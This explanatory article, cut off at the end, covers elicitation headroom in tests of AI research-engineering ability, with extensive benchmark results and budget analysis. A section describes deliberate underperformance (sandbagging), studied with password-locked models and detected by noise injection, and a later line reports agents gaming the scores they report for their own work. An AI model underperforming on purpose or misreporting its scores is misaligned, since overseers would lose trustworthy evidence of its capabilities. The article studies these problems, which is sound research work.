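# Elicitation headroom in evaluations of autonomous AI research

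## What elicitation headroom is and how AI research ability is tested

Elicitation headroom is the difference between the score an AI model got in a test and the score it could have got if the testers had drawn out more of its ability. The difference can be large. In *MLE-bench* (2024), Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-4o, one of the company's language models, on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model. They ran it in three agent programs. GPT-4o did well enough for a medal in 8.7% of the competitions with AIDE, which was built for Kaggle competitions, but in only 0.8% with MLAB, a general-purpose program. The model, the tasks and the limit of 24 hours per competition were the same. Someone who had seen only the MLAB result would have concluded that GPT-4o could hardly do this work.

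Such agent software is called a scaffold. It gives the model tools and memory, runs it in a loop of actions, and controls when it stops. Choosing a good scaffold is one part of elicitation, which means getting a system to show its ability in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, runs experiments on elicitation. The techniques in its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, and set-ups in which several copies of the model criticise each other's work. Further training also counts as elicitation. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would have.

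An agent's budget is the amount of time, tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), attempts or computing hardware it may use on a task. A capability curve plots a model's score against its budget, and the plateau is the part of the curve where a larger budget no longer raises the score. If the curve is still rising when the evaluation stops, the recorded score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) warns that an apparent plateau may come from a time-out or a cap on the number of turns rather than from the model's limit.

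Attempts are harder to count than hours or tokens. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, pass@8 is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. But an agent that must submit one solution achieves that 57% only if it can tell which of its eight attempts worked. Otherwise, it can use best-of-k, which means making k attempts and submitting the one that scores highest on some available signal, such as accuracy on data the agent has set aside for checking. That accuracy is a decent but imperfect guide to the true score. The score lost to a bad choice is the selection gap.

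### Two measures of headroom

Headroom can mean at least two things. S(b) is a model's average score at budget b, and b₀ is the budget used for the recorded result. One meaning is the distance to the plateau, S(plateau) − S(b₀), which is everything that more budget could still add. Another is the gain per doubling, S(2b₀) − S(b₀), which is what the next doubling of the budget would add.

Doublings of the budget are a natural unit because scores often rise with the logarithm of the budget. In March 2026 AISI reported that on its cyber-security tasks each doubling of the tokens per attempt added about the same absolute amount to the success rate. This means that modest improvements on hard tasks require exponentially more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues use a measure similar to the gain per doubling. They subtract the score at half the largest budget tested from the score at the largest budget,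 then divide by log₁₀2 to convert the gain from the last doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. They call the remaining growth weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points per doubling.

If every doubling adds the same g points until the plateau, and the plateau is n doublings away, the distance to it is simply n × g. So the two measures can disagree whenever n differs between domains. Take two invented domains, with scores in per cent:

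| Budget, as a multiple of the recorded run | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 48 | 23 |
| 4 | 50 | 26 |
| 16 | 50 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 50 | 50 |

The next doubling of the budget adds 8 points in domain A and 3 in domain B, so A has far more headroom when measured by gain per doubling. But A's curve flattens after a total gain of 10 points, while B's keeps climbing for ten doublings and gains 30, so B has more headroom when measured by distance to the plateau. A improves more at budgets up to eight times the original, and B improves more from sixteen times upward.

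The right measure of headroom depends on whose budget is at issue. An evaluator deciding whether to pay for another round of testing needs the gain per doubling, while someone worried about what a rich laboratory could get out of the model needs the distance to the plateau. A claim that headroom is "largest" in some domain is incomplete unless it specifies which of these it means.

Neither is easy to measure in practice. Measuring the distance to the plateau requires knowing where the plateau is, and often nobody does. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were still improving at a budget of 10 million tokens. A plateau also belongs to a particular scaffold, and a better scaffold may have a higher one. Evaluators therefore can never directly observe the full headroom in the definition, only the gap between a recorded score and the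 best score anyone has elicited so far. Percentage points are also hard to compare across tests, since a point of medal rate is not equivalent to a point of partial credit. Some evaluators avoid this last problem by reporting a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. But the time horizon also depends on the budget, as AISI found when it raised the token limit on its cyber-security tasks.

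### Gaps with other causes

Headroom is measured within a single model. When Chan and colleagues put o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, into the AIDE scaffold, it won medals in 16.9% of the competitions, about twice GPT-4o's rate. That difference is progress between models, and it would exist even if both had been tested perfectly. But AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra computing power than older models do, so a headroom figure from one generation is an unreliable guide to the next.

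Contamination pushes the recorded score in the other direction, because a model that saw a test's solutions during training may score higher than its real ability warrants. Kaggle competitions and their winning solutions are public, and in an early experiment GPT-4's base model could recite several rows of one well-known Kaggle dataset after seeing the first few. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to disguise their origins, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. They also estimated how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's web page and most popular discussion posts, and found no correlation between familiarity and GPT-4o's performance in that competition. These results are fairly reassuring about GPT-4o, but less so about later models. Contamination can also produce false headroom, since extra attempts may just give a model more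 chances to reproduce a solution it partly remembers.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to distinguish from headroom because both produce low scores. Researchers study it with password-locked models, which they train to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovers the locked ability. Adding noise inside the network can also reveal such a model, because noise gradually lowers the scores of models that are using their full ability but can raise the score of one that is deliberately underperforming. Since fine-tuning is a form of elicitation, the boundary between deliberate underperformance and headroom isn't sharp. The cause still matters because an agent that ran out of time will do better with more time, whereas a model that is deliberately underperforming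 can produce the same poor result even after a hundred hours.

### Three benchmarks

Most tests of AI research ability measure research engineering, which means building, running and improving machine-learning experiments towards a stated, measurable goal. In open-ended research, the researcher also has to choose the question, the method and the standard of success. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a similar distinction between jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write and debug code for experiments and find efficiency gains, while research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing time.

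MLE-bench, the source of the GPT-4o figures, has the most tasks of the three. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, screened 586 by hand and kept 75. They estimate that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of these in under two hours, excluding model training time, and would need more than ten hours for 15 of them. The agent gets the description and the data and has to produce a file of predictions. Grading code then scores the file, places it on the competition's human leaderboard and applies Kaggle's medal thresholds. Bronze means the top 10% in a competition with a thousand or more teams, and the top 40% in one with fewer than a hundred. The headline figure is the share of attempts that earn any medal. A perfect score would be extraordinary, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. Chan and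 colleagues acknowledge that every competition comes with a clear problem statement, clean data and a metric to optimise, while in real AI research working those out is often part of the problem.

PaperBench is closer to researchers' daily work and much harder to grade. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and agents have to replicate their empirical results without looking at the original code. Each attempt must include a script that reproduces the results on a fresh machine. For each paper, the team worked with one of its authors to write a rubric in the form of a tree. The root is something like "the core contributions have been reproduced", and the branches divide this into smaller requirements until each can simply pass or fail. There are 8,316 of these pass-or-fail requirements across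 the 20 papers. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's, so an agent can get partial credit for correct code that it never managed to run. A language model grades the attempts. The standard judge scored 0.83 on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement with human graders (the F1 score). The best agent in the main experiment, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs and PhD students reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The humans could use AI assistants, so their score doesn't measure unaided human performance. Starace and colleagues also say explicitly that they don't treat their agents' scores as the upper limit of what the models could do.

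RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues released in 2024, has only seven tasks, but it allows the most direct comparison with human experts. The tasks are open-ended, with better and worse solutions but no single right answer. An agent starts from working but weak code and tries to improve a number, typically a model's error or a program's running time, as *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) describes them. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which reuses five of the seven, lists a score formula, a starting baseline and a reference result for each. For the human comparison, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts in the same environments. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the 32-hour human figure comes from four separate eight-hour attempts, not from anyone working for 32 hours. It is therefore a best-of-k result and gives little evidence of how much further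 a person would get with four working days on one problem.

RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench differ in how much an agent can learn about its own score while it works, which matters a good deal for headroom. On most RE-Bench tasks, the agent can call a scoring function that measures its current performance exactly. On MLE-bench, a tool checks that the submission file is valid but doesn't reveal the score, so the agent has to estimate it, for example on data it has set aside. On PaperBench, the agent never sees the rubric. AISI guesses that extra budget helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. If so, it should help most on RE-Bench and least on PaperBench. Real research seems closer to PaperBench in this respect, and is often worse because no rubric exists yet.

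Cost is a major reason evaluators cap budgets. One pass through MLE-bench at 24 hours per competition takes 1,800 hours of graphics-processor time. Starace and colleagues estimate that a single 12-hour attempt by o1 costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, before grading. They chose the 12-hour limit for practical reasons. Newer, broader benchmarks are also expensive to run. *MLS-Bench* (2026) has 140 tasks in 12 research areas, and a full run needs about 700 hours on H100s, a type of high-end AI chip, which is presumably why it also comes in a lighter version.

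### The argument

Developers pay for these tests because AI that can do AI research could speed up its own development. Toner and colleagues describe two worries: that people would understand and control less of the research as AI systems did more of it, and that they would have less time to react to each new capability. In the most extreme scenarios, the improvements compound. The participants disagreed widely on how likely that is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and worth preparing for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all cover these abilities in their safety frameworks, so a reassuring test result can significantly affect a decision about a model.

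The case for distrusting such a result goes like this:

1. On tests of research engineering, a model's score keeps rising as evaluators put in more effort, through longer runs, more attempts and better scaffolds.
2. It rises further there than in other hazardous domains, such as cyber security.
3. The gains concern the ability that matters, which is automating AI research and not only the well-specified engineering inside it.
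4. Therefore a negative result, meaning an evaluation in which the system stays below the level that would indicate a dangerous capability, rules out little.

The conclusion depends less on the second premise than it might seem. If headroom were equally large in every domain, negative results would be weak everywhere, including in AI research. The first premise, however, must include the amount of headroom. Thirty points of headroom undermine a negative result that fell ten points short of the danger level, but do much less to weaken one that fell sixty points short.

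## What longer runs add to research-engineering scores

The simplest way to get more out of an agent is to let it run longer. The first experiments to test whether longer runs keep raising research-engineering scores date from 2024 and early 2025. Agents usually improved with more hours, but slowly, and human experts improved much faster over the same hours.

### Humans overtake agents

The best-known result comes from RE-Bench. According to its abstract, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours in total. The humans were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours, spread over four attempts.

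These ratios show little about how much the agents themselves gained from the extra time. To use invented scores, agents that scored 0.4 at both two and 32 hours would produce the reported ratios if human scores rose from 0.1 to 0.8. Agents that improved by half, from 0.4 to 0.6, would produce the same ratios if human scores rose from 0.1 to 1.2.

Starace and colleagues also found that humans overtook an agent that had led early, this time on PaperBench, and they reported the agent's progress in more detail. Eight human experts between them made three independent attempts at each of four papers. After a week, the team graded the attempts and let only the best one for each paper continue. Participants worked part-time over four weeks and logged their hours, including hours when their machine ran experiments unattended. OpenAI's o1 worked on the same papers for 36 hours, and the team graded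 its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. o1 was ahead at first but mostly levelled off after the first hour. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper, and were ahead after 24 hours.

The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because their curve shows the best of three attempts, while o1's shows the average of three runs. This affects when the curves cross, but it doesn't explain why o1's is so flat. On the full set of 20 papers, o1 scored 24.4% with a 12-hour limit and 26.0% with a 36-hour limit, so tripling the time added 1.6 points, or about one point per doubling.

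### Room in the task and ability in the model

A rising human curve shows that the task has room above the agent's score, but not that the model has hidden ability. On three of the PaperBench papers, humans finished about 15 points ahead of o1, so a better researcher could score at least that much higher. That lead doesn't show whether o1 could have got any of those points, and more time might not have helped it much.

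The first premise is a claim about headroom, so the evidence for it has to be the same model scoring higher in a different set-up. PaperBench contains one example. In the main experiment, the scaffold let the model end its run early, and o1 scored 13.2%. Starace and colleagues then removed that option and told the model at every turn to take only the next step towards replicating the paper. With the same 12-hour limit, o1 scored 24.4%.

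So the original result understated the score o1 could reach by at least 11 points. Some of that gain may come from the new prompts rather than the extra working time, and the same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%. Still, most of the headroom found so far for o1 on this test came from making it keep working within its 12 hours, and giving it another 24 hours added little.

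A flat curve is also weak evidence that a model could not score higher, because an agent may not use its full budget. Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours for the script that reruns a submission's experiments, but the agents' scripts finished in five and a half minutes on average.

Starace and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of strategy, with o1 writing a lot of code quickly and then failing to work out how to improve it. If they are right, the plateau reflects a real limit of o1 in that scaffold, though a scaffold with better planning might raise it.

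### GPT-4o with 100 hours and a second GPU

MLE-bench supports the premise slightly more. GPT-4o's medal rate in the AIDE scaffold rose from 8.7% with 24 hours per competition to 11.8% with 100 hours, which means medals in about two more of the 75 competitions. The gain averages about 1.5 percentage points per doubling of time, since 100 hours is roughly two doublings of 24.

Every hour, Chan and colleagues saved and graded the solution the agent ranked best. GPT-4o won many medals in the first couple of hours and gained them more slowly after that. The total sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one (the selection gap). The final count therefore understates what the agent produced during the run.

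Chan and colleagues also raised the limit on candidate solutions from 500 in the 24-hour runs to 5,000 in the 100-hour run. AIDE builds a tree of these solutions and stops when it reaches the limit, even if time remains. Any agent that had been hitting the limit in the 24-hour runs would have benefited from the higher one even without the extra hours, so the 3.1 points are the combined effect of more time and a higher limit.

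The same team also varied the number of GPUs, the chips people normally use to train neural networks. The standard machine had one GPU, and they tried machines with none and with two, partly to see whether the agent would adapt by training smaller or larger models.

| Hardware | Competitions with a medal | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No GPU | 9.1% | 1.0 |
| One GPU (standard) | 8.7% | 0.5 |
| Two GPUs | 10.2% | 2.0 |

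The differences are well within the margins of error. It's no surprise that a second GPU made no clear difference, since Chan and colleagues read several of the logs and found no attempt to use it. More surprisingly, GPT-4o did just as well without any GPU, even though serious competitors depend on one. This suggests that it won its medals mainly where small models that need little compute were good enough. Hardware would presumably affect the scores of an agent that trained large models very differently, so this experiment with GPT-4o doesn't show that hardware adds nothing to research engineering in general.

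### Agents that stop early

Agents often stopped early in these first experiments. On MLE-bench, agents in the two general-purpose scaffolds sometimes ended their runs within minutes, although they were told to keep improving the score for the full 24 hours. Agents in all three scaffolds also ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which could end a run, and they rarely considered how long their code would take. On PaperBench, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, claiming either that the replication was complete or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve.

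The problem persisted into 2026. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Seven of the tasks involve developing models, for instance by selecting training data or improving a language model through reinforcement learning. The rest involve making software faster, writing GPU code and solving algorithmic puzzles. Each task starts from a correct but deliberately poor solution, which scores 0, and the maximum score is 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68, compared with 0.50 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.36 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Xu and colleagues attribute low scores like GPT-5.4's to some models giving up after little exploration and others using all their time without producing a valid final solution, rather than to coding ability.

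The reported totals give a rough idea of how much of the allowed time went unused. The eleven models in the main comparison made three attempts at each task, or 1,188 runs. The whole evaluation took 2,544 hours, which may include other models' runs, so these runs lasted at most just over two hours on average. That is about the limit for the shortest tasks.

Xu and colleagues also found that persistence predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt. Agents that kept measuring, editing and responding to results did best. This suggests that agents benefit from more time if they use it, but the causation could partly run the other way. An agent whose edits keep working has more reason to continue, and a strong model may be both more persistent and better at each step. Each task also had a single fixed time limit, so the experiment can't show how much GPT-5.4 would have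 gained if its scaffold had prevented it from stopping early. o1's jump on PaperBench is a reason not to treat 0.36 as the highest score GPT-5.4 could reach.

### Curves from 2026

Few studies have scored recent research-engineering agents at more than one time limit. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did so on the full MLE-bench. Its agent records hypotheses about what is limiting its performance and runs experiments to test them. It won medals in 70.7% of the competitions when given 24 hours and 76.0% when given 48.

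This gain of 5.3 points from one doubling is more than three times what GPT-4o gained per doubling. But Pro² Agent was run only once at each time limit, and the difference is four medals (57 against 53). The spread that Chan and colleagues report for o1-preview implies that a single run's medal rate typically varies by about four points, so the four extra medals could easily be luck.

Even so, the room left above a score is a poor guide to what a longer run will add. GPT-4o had more than 90 points left to gain on MLE-bench and gained 3.1 from two doublings of its run time. Pro² Agent had 29 points left to gain, and its one doubling probably added something despite the noise.

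*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the technology company ByteDance, provides much better data on the shape of the curve. Of its 134 tasks, 39 are in science and machine learning. The others cover software engineering, optimisation, mathematical proof, office work and games. Experts spent an average of 57 hours on a task. The agents had 12 hours and three attempts at each task. During a run, they could submit work to a hidden grader and get feedback, such as a score or a diagnosis of what failed. The software around them also restarted runs after crashes and discouraged agents from quitting.

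The table gives the average scores of five models, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the gains calculated from their scores at different times. The last column converts the gain between 8 and 12 hours into a rate per doubling of run time.

| Model | 2 hours | 12 hours | Gain from 2 to 4 hours | Gain from 4 to 8 hours | Gain from 8 to 12 hours, per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
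| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

All five models kept improving for 12 hours, whereas o1 had levelled off after the first hour. For four of the five, each doubling of run time added less than the one before. The gains hardly shrank for the fifth, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

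These numbers may not apply directly to research engineering, for two reasons. First, the scores at each time limit pool all six kinds of task, and the separate score for science and machine learning is for 12 hours only (48.5 for Opus 4.8). Zhu and colleagues report, however, that a curve of the same general shape fits each kind of task separately. Second, they plot the best score so far, so their curves can't fall as GPT-4o's sometimes did on MLE-bench. An agent that had to pick its own final submission without the grader's help would probably gain less.

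The shape in question is an S-curve in the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the model reaches half of that ceiling, and β controls how steep the rise is. Each doubling of t adds most around t_mid and progressively less afterwards. A straight line, in which every doubling adds the same amount, fits clearly worse, with a typical error of 0.72 points against 0.39 for the S-curve. However, the straight line has one fewer adjustable number, so it should fit a little worse anyway, and three other S-shaped formulas do almost as well as this one. The data are therefore stronger evidence that scores level off than that they follow this exact equation. They also differ from AISI's cyber-security results, where each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount.

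Zhu and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first six and a half hours and predicting the rest of the 12-hour run. The typical error was less than one point for every model. The same shape held over 28 hours on 80 tasks, with only four models, and over 72 hours on 18 tasks, with only two.

If the formula is right, evaluators can use it to estimate how far a score is from the plateau. A curve through Opus 4.8's scores at two, four and eight hours plateaus at about 54 and predicts 51.3 at 12 hours, which is exactly what the model scored. On this estimate, an evaluator who stopped at two hours would have missed about 15 points, and one who stopped at 12 hours about three.

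The method is unreliable for models whose gains are not yet shrinking much. It gives GLM-5.1 a ceiling of about 66, which is higher than the ceiling for Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 scored higher at every time limit. GLM-5.1's ceiling is also sensitive to rounding. Changing its four-hour score by 0.05 points in either direction moves the ceiling to about 61 or 74. So the distance to the plateau is hardest to estimate for the models where it might be large. Zhu and colleagues caution that a fitted ceiling describes the range of times they tested and isn't necessarily an absolute limit.

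### What the extra hours are good for

Average scores rise smoothly, but progress on individual tasks is very uneven. In one EdgeBench task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to recreate the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The agent's general signal-processing edits stopped helping at a score of about 52. The grader's feedback then showed that one component was weak, the speed and separation of the two black holes. Between the fourth and fifth hours the agent raised that component from 64 to 89, its largest jump of the run, and it finished at 67 overall. Someone watching only this task could have mistaken the pause at 52 for the model's limit, so distinguishing the two requires an average over many tasks.

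A longer run also gives an agent more chances to get lucky. To separate luck from cumulative progress, Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six fresh two-hour runs with only the best result kept. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts scored 36.1. The comparison favored the restarts, because keeping the best result assumes a perfect choice among the six. The continuous run still scored higher, so the agent must have been building on its earlier work.

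Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main reason the gains shrink. Zhu and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with two sizes of context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once), 200,000 tokens and a million. If agents levelled off because they lost track of earlier work, the larger window should have helped more as the run went on, but its advantage was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. A simpler explanation is that the easy improvements come first.

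Feedback may explain part of the difference between these curves and o1's on PaperBench. We would expect this pattern if AISI's guess about the value of checking is right, because EdgeBench agents, unlike PaperBench agents, can learn from the grader while they work. But the models are also more than a year apart, and no one has separated the two causes by running o1 on EdgeBench or Opus 4.8 on PaperBench for 36 hours.

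Newer models make better use of longer runs. Zhu and colleagues picked 18 tasks on which models released since September 2025 start from similar scores, about 7 out of 100 on the first attempt, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. Although 18 tasks is a small sample, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). More frequent submissions don't account for the difference, since newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements.

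Time limits chosen for one generation of models can therefore be too short for the next. Starace and colleagues suggested that, because o1 levelled off early, evaluators could save money by shortening runs on a cheaper version of PaperBench. That was reasonable for o1. But Opus 4.8 was still gaining several points per doubling on EdgeBench between the second and eighth hours, so a limit of an hour or two would have produced a much lower score.

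## What repeated attempts add, and the problem of choosing the best one

An evaluator can also use a larger budget for several separate attempts instead of one longer run. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.7% with one 24-hour attempt, 11.8% with one 100-hour attempt, and 17.0% with six 24-hour attempts. But the 17.0% counts a medal in any of the six attempts, so it leaves out the selection gap, meaning the medals lost by submitting the wrong attempt.

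### How MLE-bench counts attempts

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o 36 times and o1-preview 16 times on every competition, both in the AIDE scaffold. From these runs they estimated the chance of at least one medal in k attempts:

pass@k = average over all competitions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

For each competition, n is the number of runs, c is the number of runs that won a medal, and k is the number of attempts allowed. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n runs, and C(n − c, k) of them include no medal. The chance that a random group of k runs contains at least one medal is therefore 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

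Suppose o1-preview won a medal in one of its 16 runs at some competition. Pass@8 for that competition is then 1 − C(15, 8)/C(16, 8) = 1 − 6,435/12,870 = 50%. This matches the even chance that a random half of the runs includes the one that won. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 40% here, and its estimates are too low on average.

Chan and colleagues report results only up to k = n/2. At k = n, the estimate for each competition would be 1 if any run had won a medal and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky run could change it from 0 to 1.

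o1-preview's score roughly doubled, from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o's score also roughly doubled over six attempts, reaching 17.0%, about what o1-preview, the stronger model, scored with one.

### Medals cluster in some competitions

These gains are large, but much smaller than they would be if a model had the same chance of a medal in every competition. If o1-preview had a 16.9% chance in each, eight independent attempts would win at least one medal in about 77% of the competitions (1 − 0.831⁸), but the actual figure was 34.1%. The same calculation for GPT-4o with six attempts gives 42%, but the actual figure was 17.0%.

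The reason is that the agent's chance of winning differs between competitions. Extra attempts add nothing where the agent always wins or can't win at all, so they help only in the competitions between these extremes.

Difficulty explains a small part of the clustering. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of its attempts at the 22 easiest competitions, 8.8% at the 38 of medium difficulty and 10.0% at the 15 hardest. If every competition in a group had that group's success rate, eight attempts at each would still win at least one medal in about 66% of the competitions. Most of the clustering must therefore come from differences between competitions of similar difficulty.

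It is hard to tell from these results how much attempts beyond the eighth would add, because two different assumptions fit both of o1-preview's scores equally well. If it had about an even chance of a medal in 34% of the competitions and no chance in the rest, further attempts would add almost nothing. If its chances varied smoothly across competitions (following a beta distribution), it would win medals in about 39% of them with 16 attempts and about 51% with 100.

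Toledo and colleagues provide better evidence on this, though for a different agent. They ran OpenAI's o3 in their own scaffold 20 times on each competition. On the 22 easiest, it won a medal in an average of 55.0% of runs. It won a medal in at least 90% of runs at seven of these competitions and never won one at five, including predicting New York taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Applying the pass@k formula to each competition's results gives an average of 77.1% with eight attempts and 77.3% with all 20, so the last 12 attempts added almost nothing on these tasks.

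Twenty runs without a medal don't prove that an agent can't win one. An agent with a 5% chance of a medal per run would fail 20 times in a row 36% of the time. In a medium-difficulty competition involving kidney images, o3 won only one medal in 20 runs, a gold. Someone who had made eight of those runs would probably have missed it.

### Choosing without knowing the score

Pass@k equals best-of-k with the true score, because if any attempt won a medal, the one with the highest true score did. An agent that picks one of its attempts at random scores pass@1 however many attempts it makes. So a user who can submit only one of eight o1-preview attempts would win a medal between 16.9% and 34.1% of the time, provided that the signal used to choose is at least slightly informative.

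Pass@8 isn't quite the upper limit of what eight runs produced, either. It assumes a perfect choice between runs, but still includes AIDE's mistakes in choosing among candidate solutions within each run.

A simple model shows how much an imperfect signal reduces the gain from choosing the best attempt. Suppose the true scores of k attempts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The agent sees only a validation score, measured on data it has set aside for checking, which equals the true score plus random noise. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores, and let m(k) be the average maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. On average, choosing by true score improves on a random attempt by m(k) × σ, while choosing by validation score improves on it by only ρ × m(k) × σ.

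The table shows the gains in units of σ, for an invented correlation of 0.6.

| Attempts | Gain when choosing by true score | Gain when choosing by validation score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

In this model, the selection gap grows with the number of attempts, but the agent's real score also grows, so more attempts never do harm on average. Real agents can do worse than in the model because their later solutions build on earlier ones that scored well on the same validation data.

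### The selection gap within a single run

Toledo and colleagues measured the selection gap on the 22 easiest competitions, using the language model DeepSeek R1 in several scaffolds. Their agents check each candidate solution by five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the training data into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part has been used as the test. At the end of the run, the agent submits the candidate with the best average score.

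The researchers then looked at what would have happened if the agent had made this last choice using the true test score, which no real competitor knows. With the same searches, medal rates would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. This is a big improvement over the original rates of roughly 40 to 47%.

In another test, the agents could also use the true score during the search. Tree search, which sometimes returns to less promising candidates, gained 9.4 points over the usual method, and an evolutionary search that combines candidates gained 12.4. Using the true score only to choose the final submission was enough to produce all of these gains. For the two greedy agents, which always build on the best candidate so far, the total gains were 15 and 16.6 points, and the final choice accounted for more than 60% of them. In most cases, then, the agents had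 already found the better solutions but failed to submit them.

Some of these 9 to 13 points are probably luck that no method of choosing could capture. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, point out that the score needed for bronze is often within 3% of the best score in the competition, so chance differences on the test data can decide whether an agent gets a medal. An agent's run contains about a hundred candidates, and picking the one with the best test score will sometimes mean picking the luckiest. Toledo and colleagues don't separate this luck from real differences in quality.

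Allowing more than one submission recovers much of the gap. When Toledo and colleagues took the three candidates with the highest validation scores and counted the best of them, the medal rate rose by about 10 points. This is closer to the conditions that human competitors had. Chan and colleagues note that Kaggle often lets people make up to five submissions a day and shows them a score on a public leaderboard. (People can be misled by such scores too. Chan and colleagues compare agents with the private leaderboard because they found that some human submissions had overfitted to the public one.)

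Choosing the best attempt becomes harder in longer runs. Toledo and colleagues extended the search to 90 hours and found that validation scores kept rising while real medal rates levelled off or fell. Their greedy agent peaked at about 53%, six points above the best result at 24 hours, and then declined. The tree-search agent began to get worse after about 50 hours.

*AIRA_2* (2026), which describes an agent that works with a hidden evaluation to avoid this problem, gives two reasons for the gap. Agents use the same validation data to guide the search and to choose the final submission, so they increasingly fit the quirks of that data. They also sometimes game the scores they report for their own work. Ordinary bugs in the checking code add to the problem, because they can make a bad solution look excellent.

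A developer could recover some of this lost score without a better model by holding back fresh data, testing a few of the agent's top candidates on it and using the one that scores best. This takes little extra work when the goal is a measurable improvement, such as a lower error rate, but it helps little with research that has no agreed way to score results.

Another model might also do some of the choosing. In most of their experiments, McFadyen and colleagues gave an agent credit if any of its submissions in a run was correct. When the agent received no feedback and they counted only its first or last submission, the success rate fell on most of their benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.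 However, none of these benchmarks tests research engineering, where checking a candidate may mean training a model for hours.

### One long run or several short ones

With a fixed total budget, more attempts mean less time for each. McFadyen and colleagues studied this trade-off by dividing the same number of tokens between one, two, five or ten separate runs. The table compares the success rates of one run and ten runs at the largest budget they tested on each benchmark. The last column gives the total budget at which ten runs started to do better than one.

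| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

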